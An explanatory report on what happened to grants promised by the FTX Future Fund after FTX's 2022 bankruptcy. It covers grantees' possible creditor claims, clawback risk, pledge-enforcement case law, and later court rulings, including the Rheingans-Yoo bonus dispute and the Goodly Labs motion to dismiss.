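# Unpaid FTX Future Fund grants: grantees' claims in the bankruptcy and the funders who stepped in

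## What had the Future Fund promised, and what was still unpaid when FTX collapsed?

FTX was a Bahamas-based exchange where customers bought, sold and stored cryptocurrencies. Sam Bankman-Fried started it in 2019, and by late 2022 it had more than a million users and ranked third in the world by trading volume. He also owned most of Alameda Research, a trading firm he had co-founded in 2017. Bankman-Fried often told journalists that he had gone into finance to make as much money as he could and give it away. Followers of effective altruism, a movement to find out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time, call this "earning to give".

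In February 2022 FTX's non-profit arm, the FTX Foundation, launched the FTX Future Fund to support projects that might improve humanity's long-term prospects. The fund planned to distribute at least $100 million that year and thought it could, in principle, distribute $1 billion (FTX Future Fund, 2022). Its interests included the safe development of artificial intelligence, protection against engineered pandemics, better institutions and effective altruism itself. Nick Beckstead ran the fund, having previously worked at Open Philanthropy, the largest other funder of AI safety. His team included Leopold Aschenbrenner, Ketan Ramakrishnan and William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher who had co-founded effective altruism. Avital Balwit joined a few months later.

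Most of the money came from Bankman-Fried, and three of his senior colleagues, Caroline Ellison, Gary Wang and Nishad Singh, gave much of the rest. These three made up the foundation's board, according to a New York Times article that the Khaleej Times reprinted. Bankman-Fried told the New York Times in October 2022 that he had set up no endowment. He said his giving was "more of a pay-as-we-go thing" because he did not have enough ready cash for anything else. Grants that the Future Fund had promised but not yet paid therefore depended on Bankman-Fried still having the money when they came due.

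### From application to payment

The Future Fund awarded grants in several ways. Its open call ran for three weeks, to 21 March 2022, and drew more than 1,700 applications, of which it accepted 69. The team preferred regranting. In a progress report that June, the FTX Future Fund (2022) said it had given more than 100 outside people budgets of between $100,000 and a few million dollars each. These regrantors recommended grants to the fund instead of paying them out themselves. Staff checked the recommendations mainly for possible harm and conflicts of interest, and typically approved them within 72 hours. Staff also chose grants themselves, including most of the largest ones. By June the team had drafted some prizes that it planned to offer next, and had awarded money for other people's contests, such as $900,000 for a blogging prize and $50,000 for a competition on detecting hidden misbehaviour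 in neural networks.

After the fund told an applicant that it had approved a grant, the two sides completed the paperwork and a grant agreement. One of several legal entities connected with FTX then transferred the money, in one payment or, for some multi-year grants, in instalments. University administrators needed more information before they could deal with the foundation, and asked for its address, full name and tax status in comments under the launch announcement.

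Recipients could also back out between the announcement and the agreement, and at least two did. The fund offered $7.5 million to Our World in Data, a non-profit that publishes statistics on global problems. Our World in Data's trustees refused the money after their own checks, its director told Kahn (2022) in *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity*. MITRE, an American research organisation, decided not to finalise a $485,000 grant for work on bioweapons and asked the fund to take it off the website. Yet the fund's team had named a MITRE project among its successful biosecurity grants in the June report. The public list therefore recorded the grants the fund had decided to make, whether or not the recipients had signed for or received the money.

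### The totals, and how little they reveal about payment

By June 2022 the fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. It expected to add roughly $25 million soon.

| Route | Grants and investments | Value | Of which AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regranting | 168 | about $31M | 60, worth $11M |
| Open call | 69 | about $26M | 15, worth $5M |
| Staff-led | 25 | about $73M | 1, worth $5M |
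| All | 262 | about $132M | 76, worth $20M |

The columns do not quite add up because the fund rounded its figures. AI accounted for 29% of the grants and 15% of the money, but the true share for AI safety was probably somewhat higher. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, a forum with a good deal of AI safety discussion, had a staff-led grant of $2 million. That grant must be listed under another heading, because the only staff-led grant under "Artificial Intelligence" was worth $5 million.

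The grants varied widely in size. Forty-one grants of $500,000 or more accounted for $109 million of the total, while 119 grants of less than $50,000 came to only $2 million. Most of the money was promised to a few dozen organisations and companies, though most of the recipients were individuals and small projects. In AI, the typical route was a regrant, often a few thousand dollars for a student's summer of research or a year's salary for someone changing careers.

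The last total before the collapse was $160 million, as of 1 September. It very likely includes regrants, because it roughly equals the June figure plus the expected $25 million. It excludes anything the fund promised in its final ten weeks.

None of these figures measures money paid, though journalists have often treated them as if they did. Howcroft (2023), in *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment*, writes that the fund "spent" the $132 million, which is wrong, and reports in the same article on a Cambridge student whose grant had never arrived. Kahn writes that the fund "awarded" $160 million, which is fair. A Bloomberg reporter posting on the Effective Altruism Forum as ZekeFaux asked how much of the $160 million in "committed grants" the fund had paid out.

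Neither the Future Fund nor the FTX Foundation appears to have published a figure for the unpaid grants. The only one in circulation comes from an anonymous person familiar with the fund, who told Bloomberg in November 2022 that some $90 million of promised grants would never be paid. Financial Advisor ran the article as *Sam Bankman-Fried’s Red Flags Were Seen In All Corners Of His Empire*. This figure is separate from one the foundation gave the New York Times in October, when it said it had given away $140 million, $90 million of it through the Future Fund. The newspaper could not establish how much of that had reached recipients and how much was due in later instalments.

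If the fund had paid out $90 million and still owed $90 million, it would have committed $180 million in total. That is $20 million more than the September total, which is plausible for a fund that was still making grants in the autumn. If the September total was close to final, the fund had paid about $70 million. Either way, roughly half of what the Future Fund promised was unpaid, but this estimate rests on one unnamed source, and it is unclear whether that source had subtracted grants that recipients had turned down.

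### Nine days in November

The collapse began on 2 November 2022, when the news site CoinDesk reported that a large part of Alameda's assets was FTT, a digital token that FTX had issued. Binance, a rival exchange, then announced that it would sell its large holding of FTT. The token's price fell, and customers rushed to withdraw about $6 billion from FTX, which could not pay them all. It emerged that FTX had lent customers' deposits to Alameda. On 8 November Binance provisionally agreed to buy FTX, but it pulled out a day later. On 11 November FTX, Alameda and more than a hundred affiliated companies filed for bankruptcy in Delaware. Bankman-Fried resigned as chief executive, and a jury convicted him of fraud a year later.

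All five members of the Future Fund's staff resigned the evening before the bankruptcy filing, in an open letter that Reynolds (2022), in *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit*, dates to Thursday 10 November. In the letter, *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned*, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues wrote that they had "fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity" of the businesses that had financed them, and that they could no longer process grants. They thought it likely that there were "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor", but did not say which grants or how much money was involved. They gave an email address and offered to answer grantees' questions as private individuals.

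The people who knew what the fund had promised to each grantee now had no authority to pay it. In May, Beckstead had told Beaty and Gamboa (2022, *Facebook co-founder blames Sam Bankman-Fried’s ‘effective altruism’ mindset for FTX troubles*) that about five people worked at the foundation and that the set-up was "a bit shoestring".

### What bankruptcy means for someone with a promise

FTX filed under Chapter 11 of the US Bankruptcy Code, which lets a company reorganise or sell itself off in an orderly way under a court's protection. The companies in the filing are called debtors, and anyone they owe money to is a creditor. Creditors may no longer try to collect their debts outside the court. The debtors' assets form the estate, and the court eventually allows payments from it.

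In a bankruptcy, some creditors get paid before others. A secured creditor, such as a mortgage lender, has a right to a particular piece of property if the debt goes unpaid, while an unsecured creditor has only the debt. Postillion's *FTX Proof of Claim Primer*, a lawyer's guide for people whom FTX owed money, explains that the law gives priority to some unsecured debts, among them wages, taxes and the cost of running the bankruptcy. Ordinary unsecured creditors come after these and share what remains in proportion to their claims. If there is enough for 30 cents on the dollar, someone with a valid claim for $100,000 gets $30,000.

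At best, grantees could hope to be treated as unsecured creditors, alongside many others. FTX's customer accounts were short by about $8 billion. Some customers were arguing, as the Harvard Law School Bankruptcy Roundtable (2023) noted in January, that their deposits had never belonged to FTX and should be returned to them ahead of payments to unsecured creditors. If they won, there would be less for everyone else. Grantees also needed a claim against one of the companies that had filed for bankruptcy, and the FTX Foundation, which had made most of the fund's grants, had not filed.

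A charity that had already received its whole grant could still lose it. The managers of a bankrupt estate can try to recover payments that the debtor made before it failed and divide the money among creditors, which lawyers call a clawback. The simplest kind covers payments made in the 90 days before the filing, or in the full year before it if the recipient was an insider. A second kind can reach back about two years and usually targets large or irregular transfers, though the recipient need not have done anything wrong.

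### Who was left waiting

Many recipients had received nothing. The biggest known case is the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs conferences and supports student groups. The fund promised it almost $14 million in March 2022, and none of it had arrived eight months later. That grant alone would make up about 15% of the $90 million. Bloomberg also found that the Institute for Progress, a think tank, was still waiting for almost half a million dollars promised in May, and a Harvard undergraduate was waiting for $30,000 promised in April. Some recipients had planned around the promised money for half a year or more.

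Others had received only part of their money. The clearest example is the news organisation ProPublica, which was funded by a sister charity, Building a Stronger Future, that Bankman-Fried had set up with his brother. The charity had promised ProPublica $5 million in three yearly payments, made the first in February 2022 and put the other two on hold. Future Fund grantees paid in instalments faced the same problem, having already hired people or begun work on the strength of the first payment. Goodly Labs, which was building a tool against misinformation, is a borderline case. It had received $500,000 and been told to expect as much as $30 million in 2023. It had made detailed plans for the larger sum, but that expectation is hard to count as a committed grant.

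Grantees that had been paid in full worried that they might have to return the money, and those afraid to spend it could not use it to pay salaries. 1Day Sooner, a charity that works on pandemic preparedness, received $350,000 in August 2022 and decided not to spend it for the time being. It had already spent an earlier $25,000 from North Dimension, a company that was now among the debtors. Bloomberg's source put North Dimension's grants within the 90-day window at around $10 million. By April 2023, Mark Felger, a lawyer, had heard from about a dozen recipients of between $100,000 and $2 million, many of whom planned to "sit tight". None of those he had spoken to had received a formal demand.

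The people hardest to count had no grant of their own and were waiting for an intermediary to pass on the Future Fund's money. The fund's largest grant, $15 million, went to Longview Philanthropy to make its own grants. Another $5 million was for the Atlas Fellowship, which gave scholarships to high school students, and smaller sums were for prizes and a summer course in machine-learning safety. Whether a scholar or prize-winner lost out depended on whether the fund had paid the intermediary in time and whether the intermediary now felt safe spending the money. People whom a regrantor had encouraged were in an even weaker position if the fund's staff had not yet approved the recommendation. The fund had set aside more than $100 million for regrantors, who had used about $31 million of it by mid-June, and much of the rest may never have been promised to anyone.

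## Could a grantee claim an unpaid grant in the bankruptcy?

In the days after FTX filed for bankruptcy, Open Philanthropy's managing counsel told grantees that anyone with a binding agreement to receive money might qualify as an unsecured creditor, but warned that there might be nothing left for such creditors. A grantee making a claim had to show that the promise was binding and that one of the bankrupt companies had made it. For most grantees, the second was probably harder to show.

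### Was the promise binding?

A bankruptcy court treats a promise as a debt only if the creditor could have enforced it under ordinary state law. A bare promise of a gift usually isn't enforceable, because a promise normally becomes a contract only if the other side gives something in exchange (called "consideration"), such as money, work or a promise of its own.

A recipient who gave nothing in exchange for a promise can sometimes enforce it through promissory estoppel. The donor must have had reason to expect that the recipient would act on the promise, the recipient must have done so and stand to lose as a result, and enforcement must be the only way to avoid injustice. A law review article by Abely describes this as the most common way for charities to enforce pledges.

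Some states make it easier for charities to enforce pledges. Section 90(2) of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of American contract law, treats a charitable pledge as binding without proof that anyone relied on it. The Restatement is not itself law, and only Iowa and New Jersey appeared to have adopted this rule by 2005. Ohio's supreme court reached a similar result for written pledges in 1897, while California courts look for reliance, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2015). A 2009 proposal to make all written pledges to charities enforceable in California never became law.

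Even where the special rule does not apply, judges have often stretched the ordinary rules to help charities. In *Allegheny College v. National Chautauqua County Bank* (1927), a donor pledged money for a memorial fund in her name and paid $1,000 of it early. New York's highest court held that the college had implicitly promised to maintain the memorial by accepting the $1,000, and that this promise was consideration for the rest of the pledge. A Future Fund grantee who had accepted a first instalment and agreed to spend it on a particular project could make much the same argument.

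Bankruptcy judges have disagreed about how far to enforce unpaid pledges to charities. In Massachusetts, Gabriel (1984), in *In re Morton Shoe Co. Inc*, allowed a charity's entire claim for $20,000 that a shoe company had pledged and never paid. He accepted the charity's agreement to use the money for its charitable purposes as consideration. The charity had also set budgets, made commitments and borrowed from banks in reliance on the pledges it had received.

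An Arizona bankruptcy judge, by contrast, rejected a claim for an unpaid pledge. Bashas', a supermarket company, had promised a hospital's fundraising campaign $250,000 over ten years and had paid $40,000 by the time it filed for bankruptcy in 2009. The hospital's foundations claimed $145,000. In *Memorandum Decision*, Judge Marlar (2011) ruled against them because Bashas' had asked for nothing in return and the hospital had finished its new building without most of the money. He added that paying ordinary trade creditors mattered more than honouring a charitable pledge.

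On appeal, Martone (2012), in *In re Bashas' Inc*, agreed and called it "greedy" for a charity to insist on a gift that the donor could no longer afford. He thought the claim would have failed even under the Restatement's special rule, because the hospital still had to show injustice, and the real injustice would have been to creditors who had supplied goods and services. *Pledges By Debtors To Nonprofits May Not Be Enforceable After Bankruptcy*, published on JD Supra, noted that the decision could concern nonprofits if other courts followed it.

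*In Re 375 Park Avenue Associates, Inc* (Blackshear, 1995), a New York ruling, is the most awkward for FTX grantees because it shows that a charity can have a binding promise and still lose. Eli Jacobs had pledged $3 million towards archives for the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, which agreed to name them after him. Jacobs went bankrupt without paying any of it. Blackshear did not accept the naming as consideration. But he thought the pledge could have become binding when the museum's council borrowed against it or began work on the archives, though he needed more evidence about the dates.

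Blackshear then turned to fraudulent transfer law, which can apply even if nobody intended fraud. It lets an estate cancel a promise that the debtor made while insolvent if the debtor received too little economic value in return. Goodwill and a name on a wall were worth nothing to Jacobs's creditors, so his pledge could be cancelled if he was insolvent when he made it. Blackshear had no evidence of whether he was, and left the question open.

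Section 548 of the Bankruptcy Code gives an estate a similar power over promises made in the two years before a bankruptcy, a period that covers everything the Future Fund promised. Congress has since protected modest charitable gifts by individuals, but not gifts by companies. FTX's managers could therefore have argued that even a signed, binding grant agreement was void against creditors. They would have had to show that the company was insolvent when it made the promise, which is harder to show for a promise made in March 2022 than for one made that October.

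None of these rulings bound the Delaware court that handled FTX, and the governing state law could differ between grants, but they suggest which grantees had the best chance. A student who signed an agreement to spend the summer on a particular AI safety project, and turned down a paid job to do it, had both given something in return for the promise and relied on it. An established charity that would have done the same work anyway had a weaker claim, as did a grantee that found other money and finished the project. Someone who had only an encouraging conversation with a regrantor probably had no promise to enforce.

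### Who had made the promise?

The FTX Foundation was the main legal entity behind the Future Fund's grants. Its other name, FTX Philanthropy, Inc., appeared on at least one grantee's agreement and bank transfer. Some money was due to come from donor-advised funds belonging to the foundation's board members. A donor-advised fund is an account at a charity. The charity legally owns the money once it is donated, but the donor can recommend grants. The foundation and these charities were outside the bankruptcy, but Alameda Research and North Dimension, which also paid some grants, were debtors.

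A grantee whose agreement was with the FTX Foundation therefore could not simply claim the unpaid grant from Alameda. The grantee could still have sued the foundation, but the foundation seems to have had little money once transfers from FTX and its founders stopped.

The company that paid a grant instalment may not have been the one that promised the grant. If the foundation signed a grant agreement and North Dimension sent the first instalment, the payment alone did not make North Dimension liable for the rest. The grantee would have needed evidence that North Dimension had taken on the obligation, or that the foundation had signed on North Dimension's behalf.

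FTX's chaotic records gave grantees some limited help. According to FTX's *Disclosure Statement* (2024), the group had run its many companies without proper governance, and its new managers could not reliably assign every asset and claim to a particular company. FTX's reorganisation plan (2024) therefore merged most of the debtors into a single trust for the purpose of paying creditors. This meant it hardly mattered whether Alameda or North Dimension had made a promise, but the merger did not include the FTX Foundation.

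A grantee might have argued that the foundation was so entangled with FTX that the court should ignore the boundary between them. Courts do this only in unusual cases, though FTX was an unusual case. The argument was also risky, because if the foundation's money was really FTX's money, the estate would find it easier to demand the return of grants the foundation had already paid.

The estate could still try to recover grants that the foundation had paid. Section 550(a)(2) of the Bankruptcy Code allows it to follow an improper transfer from the first recipient to later ones. If Alameda gave money to the foundation and the foundation gave it to a grantee, the estate could pursue the grantee once it had shown that Alameda's transfer was recoverable. Later recipients have a defence if they gave value for the money, acted in good faith and did not know that the transfer was open to challenge.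 An employee whom a grantee had paid for work would normally meet that test. The grantee itself might not, because it had received a gift. People with foundation grants could therefore face clawbacks without having a claim of their own.

### The deadline and the queue

Creditors had until 4 p.m. Eastern time on 30 June 2023 to file a proof of claim, except for customers and government bodies, who had until 29 September. The court can accept a late claim if the creditor has a good enough excuse, but a grantee who had merely decided to wait would have struggled to provide one.

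Grantees had reasons to delay filing a claim. In the first half of 2023, few could have expected unsecured creditors to be repaid in full. Filing also gave the bankruptcy court more power to decide any clawback against the filer, which mattered most to grantees outside the United States. A grantee who had received part of a grant might reasonably have preferred not to attract attention.

By 2024 the prospects looked very different. Under the plan, ordinary unsecured claims (Class 6A) would be paid in full, plus interest, if there was enough money. The interest rate was the lowest of 9%, any rate in the contract and any other rate the court set, unless the parties agreed otherwise. Claims of $50,000 or less went into a separate class, 7C, for faster payment. Many individual researchers' grants were small enough for this class, and someone owed slightly more could reduce their claim to $50,000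 to qualify.

In May 2024, FTX expected to have about $12.8 billion in cash when the plan took effect, against roughly $11.2 billion of allowable creditor claims. That was enough to pay every non-governmental creditor in full. The Block's *FTX plans to pay billions more to creditors for compensation* reported an expected payment of 118% on claims below $50,000. Payments would be based on each claim's dollar value when FTX filed for bankruptcy, which disadvantaged customers whose cryptocurrency had since risen in price but not grantees who had been promised dollars.

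Administrative costs, priority taxes, secured debts and the small claims in Class 7C still ranked ahead of Class 6A. Then 66% of the money left in the general pool went towards the shortfall in customers' accounts before ordinary unsecured creditors shared in the rest. Customers could therefore expect their money sooner, even though the plan aimed to pay both groups in full.

Full payment also weakened the moral argument in the Bashas' case. Paying grantees would no longer have reduced what customers recovered of the amounts FTX owed them when it filed. It would have reduced what was left for government agencies that had agreed to wait, and some of that money was meant to go back to customers as extra compensation. The estate therefore still had a reason to object to grantees' claims, and the plan gave it at least a year after taking effect to do so. It would pay nothing on a disputed claim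 until the dispute was resolved.

### How a clawback affects a claim

Section 502(d) of the Bankruptcy Code prevents creditors from collecting on a claim while keeping money they should return. The plan applied this rule to anyone who had received a recoverable payment. A grantee who had received $100,000 and was owed another $200,000 might therefore get nothing on the $200,000 until the two sides settled what should happen to the $100,000.

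Describing the promise as a debt could also expose a grantee to clawback. The 90-day clawback under section 547 covers only preferences, which are payments by an insolvent debtor on an existing debt that leave the creditor better off than a liquidation would. For nearly all the FTX companies, the 90 days began on 13 August 2022. A pure gift cannot be a preference because it does not pay off a debt. But a grantee who insisted that Alameda had owed the whole grant also conceded that any instalment received after 13 August had paid part of that debt.

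Even if the instalment counted as a gift, the estate could seek its return, because section 548 covers an insolvent debtor's payments as well as its promises. Here it helps the grantee to describe the promise as a debt, since the law treats paying off a debt as receiving value. The estate's best reply would be Blackshear's reasoning. If the original promise was itself a fraudulent transfer, the estate could cancel it and then treat the instalment as a gift.

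On balance, a grantee with a large unpaid amount and an agreement signed by one of the debtors should probably have argued that the unpaid money was a debt. Without a debt there was nothing to claim, and the instalment already received was at risk either way. A grantee who had received nearly the whole grant had much less to gain from that argument.

Grantees had some defences against a preference claim. They could argue that the instalment was an ordinary payment on its normal schedule, though a grant programme only months old had little history to compare it with. They could also argue that if unsecured creditors were going to be paid in full, an early instalment had left nobody better off. That argument was not decisive, because courts imagine a liquidation on the date of the bankruptcy filing, and FTX's later recovery depended partly on successful asset sales and on government agencies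 standing aside. Arguing that the grantee had given FTX new value by doing good work would have been less effective, because that work did not replenish the money available to creditors.

If a grantee returned the money, section 502(h) would treat any claim arising from that recovery as though it had existed before the bankruptcy. For example, if a supplier has to return $10,000 that a debtor paid on a valid invoice, the invoice is unpaid again and the supplier can claim $10,000. These claims can arise long after the ordinary filing deadline, and the bankruptcy rules normally allow 30 days from a final judgment to file one.

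In 2024 an anonymous member of an organisation that the estate had contacted argued that FTX grantees could use this rule. The writer, who was not a lawyer, pointed out that FTX expected to pay unsecured creditors in full. A grantee that returned $100,000 might therefore become an unsecured creditor and eventually get $100,000 back, which would make returning the money largely pointless. The writer knew of at least one charity executive who had assumed that any returned money could not be recovered.

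Someone replied that returning a donation, unlike returning the payment on an invoice, does not revive a debt, because a charity gives its donor nothing of value in exchange. The writer answered that Alameda in 2022 had valued the grantees' work for its own sake, whatever its new managers thought. This is a reasonable account of why people give to charity, but it is a weak argument in bankruptcy law because Blackshear looked for economic benefit to the donor's estate, and creditors cannot be paid out of a donor's moral satisfaction.

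The argument is much stronger for a grantee with a binding promise from a debtor. If the grantee returned an instalment as a preference, that part of the grant would be unpaid again, like the supplier's invoice. The plan had a special category for customers' replacement claims but none for grantees'. Grantees' claims would presumably have fallen into Class 6A or, if small enough, Class 7C.

### One grant, several outcomes

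Suppose the Future Fund promised a research group $300,000, and the group received the first $100,000 on 1 September 2022, 71 days before the bankruptcy. The other $200,000 never arrived.

If the FTX Foundation made the promise, the group has no direct claim on the estate for the $200,000. It might have to return the $100,000 if the estate can trace the money to a debtor and prove that the transfer was recoverable. Returning it would probably not create a new claim, since no debtor had owed the group anything.

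Now suppose Alameda signed the agreement and the group filed a claim for $200,000 before the deadline. If the promise stands and the group keeps its instalment, full payment of the claim brings its total to $300,000, and interest at 9% would add about $18,000 a year. If the group has to return the instalment as a preference, its claim grows to $300,000, so full payment leaves it with the same total before interest. But if the court cancels the promise as a fraudulent transfer, the group could lose both the claim and the instalment.

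Finally, the group could settle. Suppose it returns half of the instalment and each side gives up all its claims against the other in a mutual release. The group keeps $50,000 and no longer risks a lawsuit, but it gives up its claim for the unpaid $200,000 and any new claim for the $50,000 it returned, unless the settlement expressly preserves them.

The table compares these outcomes with what the group would have had if creditors had received only 30 cents on the dollar. It leaves out interest and legal fees.

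| Outcome | Total if creditors receive 100% | Total if creditors receive 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation promised; group keeps instalment | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Foundation promised; group returns instalment | $0 | $0 |
| Alameda promised; claim succeeds and group keeps instalment | $300,000 | $160,000 |
| Alameda promised; group returns instalment as a preference and claims $300,000 | $300,000 | $90,000 |
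| Alameda promised; court cancels promise and group returns instalment | $0 | $0 |
| Group returns half and signs a mutual release | $50,000 | $50,000 |

A release could have cost the group $250,000 if Alameda had signed the grant agreement, but very little if the foundation had, because then the group had no real claim to give up. The group needed to check who had signed before agreeing to a release.

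## What did the court and the estate do with claims over charitable money?

No Future Fund grantee appears to have said publicly that they filed a proof of claim for an unpaid grant, and no ruling on such a claim has been found. Grantees may still have filed claims, and the estate did not necessarily reject them.

The estate deals with many small claims in bulk, so a student's claim for $30,000 could have succeeded or failed without anyone outside the case noticing. In an omnibus objection, the estate lists a large number of claims and asks the judge to strike them out or change them all at once. By April 2025 it had reached its 157th, which concerned customer claims for which it denied any liability. A creditor named Dikshit attached a copy of that objection to papers on the US Securities and Exchange Commission's website. *FTX Trust Cleared For $600M Disputed Claim Fund Reduction* (Sullivan,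 2026) reported that the FTX Recovery Trust had by June 2026 processed thousands of claims that were either allowed or modified. The court therefore let it take $600 million out of its reserve for disputed claims.

### Ross Rheingans-Yoo's $650,000

The closest thing to a test case came from an employee, Ross Rheingans-Yoo. He had been a trader at Jane Street, where Bankman-Fried had also worked, and Bankman-Fried recruited him in early 2022 to help give FTX's money away. They worked out the terms in a shared Google Doc, according to Bloomberg News' *FTX Employee Recruited by Sam Bankman-Fried Wants $275,000 Bonus* (2023). He would be a program officer of the FTX Foundation on a base salary of $100,000, and he expected to run Latona Bioscience Group, a non-profit that put FTX money into life sciences companies.

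The bonus was worth far more than the salary. The fullest account is jk's anonymous article, *FTX, Dead for 3 Years, Donates $650,000*. It gets the year of the main ruling wrong, so it needs some caution, but it fits Bloomberg's shorter reports. According to jk, the Google Doc promised a discretionary bonus of at least $1 million, half in cash and half as donations to charities that Rheingans-Yoo would choose. In September 2022, Bankman-Fried told him he would get $650,000 in cash for the first half of the year and another $650,000 in grants to any effective altruist charity he liked.

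FTX paid him $375,000 of the cash about two months before it went bankrupt. He had not yet named a charity for the other half of the bonus. He filed claims for the remaining $275,000 in cash and for the $650,000 in grants, which Bloomberg News reported as "foundation direction units". The estate replied that it owed him no more cash because he had chosen to take part of the bonus as options in FTX companies. He denied making that choice.

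By then the estate was also suing Rheingans-Yoo, in a case filed in July 2023 to recover about $71.5 million that it said the foundation and Latona had taken from mixed customer and company funds. It called Latona a "sham" and accused Rheingans-Yoo of helping Bankman-Fried breach his duties to the company. Rheingans-Yoo swore he had known nothing of the fraud. His lawyers said that Latona was a properly formed non-profit, financed by loans from Alameda, and that he had met the founders and executives of the organisations it might support. This larger lawsuit was still going on in early 2026, and it probably explains some of the estate's persistence over a sum that was tiny by the standards of the case.

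The court eventually decided that Rheingans-Yoo was entitled to the $650,000 for charity, jk writes. It must have ruled before late September 2025, because by then the two sides were arguing about where the money should go. It is unclear which FTX company the court held to the promise. That matters for grantees because Rheingans-Yoo got an allowed claim in the bankruptcy even though the foundation that gave him his title was not part of it.

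Rheingans-Yoo first chose Manifold for Charity, the charitable arm of a prediction market company. According to jk, the trust objected that it was already suing Manifold to recover earlier payments and that Rheingans-Yoo sat on the charity's board, so he would have a say in spending the money. It also argued that the donation would repeat the pattern of the original fraud, in which insiders used creditors' money to help their friends' charities and their own reputations. The objection about the board seat was fair. The last argument was weaker, because the court had already decided that he was owed the money.

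Rheingans-Yoo called the opposition a bad-faith "vendetta" in a filing of 26 September 2025 and asked the court to impose sanctions on the trust, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Ex-FTX Employee Fights to Give Bonus to Effective Altruist Group* (2025). The trust answered that the request was a tactic to scare it off, according to *FTX Trust Fights To Claw Back $650K Charity Donation* (Perera, 2025). The trust was trying to stop a payment to a charity, not to recover a grant that FTX made before it failed, although headlines like Perera's call the dispute a clawback.

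He then offered to send the money to 1Day Sooner, the pandemic preparedness charity that had set aside its own FTX grant in 2022. This dealt with the board seat problem, but the trust still refused. In jk's account, its lawyers now argued that the court's order referred to "the" effective altruist charity, not "any" such charity, so Rheingans-Yoo had one choice and had used it on Manifold. *FTX Does Some Effective Altruism* (Levine, 2026), a Bloomberg column, discussed the dispute under the heading "'The' vs. 'a'".

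On 20 January 2026, Judge Karen Owens ruled that the money could go to 1Day Sooner because the trust had no credible basis for opposing it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-FTX Employee Can Give Bonus to Effective Altruism Group* (2026). Sullivan (2026) reported in *FTX Trust Hit With Sanctions After Ch. 11 Donation Fight Loss* that she thought the trust's efforts had harmed everyone involved, and that the trust now faced sanctions.

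The trust filed a notice of appeal two days later. Bloomberg Law's *FTX Trust to Appeal Over Ex-Employee's Donation of Bonus Pay* (2026) describes the dispute as being over whether to allow Rheingans-Yoo's claim, so the appeal may concern more than the choice of charity. The federal district court in Delaware opened the case on 23 January as number 1:26-cv-00078, according to the docket information in Lever (2026), *FTX Trust To Appeal Loss On Ch. 11 Charity Claim Dispute*. No decision on the appeal had surfaced by early December 2026.

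### Why an employee had the better claim

Rheingans-Yoo's claim was for pay, so this was not a win for grantees. FTX had offered him the charitable half of his bonus as part of his pay for working there. A promise of pay for work has consideration on both sides, so he did not need promissory estoppel or any special rule for charities. It also mattered little that the money would go to a charity, since an employee who asks for part of a bonus to go to a food bank has still earned the whole bonus.

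Pay is also harder to attack as a fraudulent transfer than a donation is. An insolvent company that promises a salary normally gets work of roughly the same value in return, whereas Blackshear found that putting a donor's name on a museum archive gave creditors nothing of economic value. The estate could have argued that $1.3 million was far too much for a few months' work, or that work on Bankman-Fried's philanthropy was worth nothing to FTX's creditors. The word "discretionary" would also have helped the estate, at least until Bankman-Fried told Rheingans-Yoo the amount.

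A grantee's work usually benefits the public and not the donor, so the comparison with Rheingans-Yoo is limited, though it fits some grantees better than others. A reader commenting on *FTX, Golden Geese, and The Widow's Mite*, a blogger's essay about what to do with FTX money, pointed out that an individual who works on a grant could have sold that labour to someone else. A charity that receives $500,000 for cancer research and spends it on cancer research has no similar loss. The reader was discussing who should feel obliged to return money, but the distinction also applies to unpaid promises. Someone the Future Fund had hired to do a task for the fund itself would have had an even stronger case.

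### Following money through the foundation

On 12 August 2025, the court rejected a former FTX customer's claim for nearly $700,000 because he had failed to prove his allegations about the later handling of money donated to FTX's charity (Geoghegan, 2025, *Judge Denies Charitable Donation Claim In FTX Ch. 11*). He was not a grantee, and nobody had promised him a grant. His case is still a warning to anyone whose claim depended on what happened inside the foundation, because the claimant had to explain what happened and FTX's records were a mess.

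The trust has had more success when it is the one arguing that the FTX Foundation's money was connected to the debtors. Goodly Labs, the misinformation project, received $500,000 in March 2022 and another $185,000 on 17 October, less than four weeks before the bankruptcy. The estate sued to recover both payments. Goodly asked the court to dismiss the case, partly because the money had come from the Foundation, which was not a debtor. Owens refused on 27 February 2026 in the *Memorandum Order Regarding Defendant’s Motion to Dismiss the Complaint* of the US Bankruptcy Court for the District of Delaware.

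A federal appeals court had held in an earlier case that a payment by a company outside the bankruptcy does not count as a fraudulent transfer. This general rule favoured Goodly, but Owens thought the trust had alleged enough to show that the money really belonged to the debtors. Bankman-Fried and his circle controlled both the debtors and the foundation, most of the foundation's money came from Alameda, and the payments went from the debtors through the foundation to Goodly on the same day. She also accepted, for now, that the foundation could have been the debtors' "alter ego", meaning the law might treat them as one.

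Because this was a ruling on a complaint, Owens had to assume that the trust's factual allegations were true. The trust must still prove them. Owens also left open whether the trust is entitled to use the alter ego theory in this way.

The ruling is still awkward for the estate, because grantees with an unpaid promise from the foundation would have needed the same alter ego argument that the trust has now made. If the trust wins on that basis, it could hardly argue that the foundation's promises had nothing to do with the debtors. This comes too late for almost all of those grantees, because the deadline for filing a claim had passed more than two and a half years before the ruling.

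Other parts of Owens's reasoning would hurt a grantee. The trust alleged that donations made Bankman-Fried look like a philanthropist while he was stealing customers' money. Owens found it easy to see how a good reputation could have hidden the fraud and attracted investors, and she let the trust pursue a claim that the insiders made the payments with actual intent to defraud creditors. That claim does not require proof that FTX was insolvent on the day of the grant. The estate could also have used the same theory against a signed agreement for an unpaid grant.

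Owens did dismiss a separate claim for unjust enrichment, because the trust had not alleged that Goodly knew about the fraud or did anything wrong. She gave the trust 30 days to ask to try again.

### Grantees who settled

Most of the money the estate recovered from charities came without a lawsuit. A lawyer at Open Philanthropy pointed grantees to the figures in *FTX Examiner Report*, a 2024 forum post about the findings of a court-appointed independent examiner. The estate's lawyers worked down a list of more than 1,200 charitable donations by FTX companies, starting with the largest, and decided that the smallest were not worth the cost of pursuing. By the time of the report, they had collected about $70 million from over 50 non-profits.

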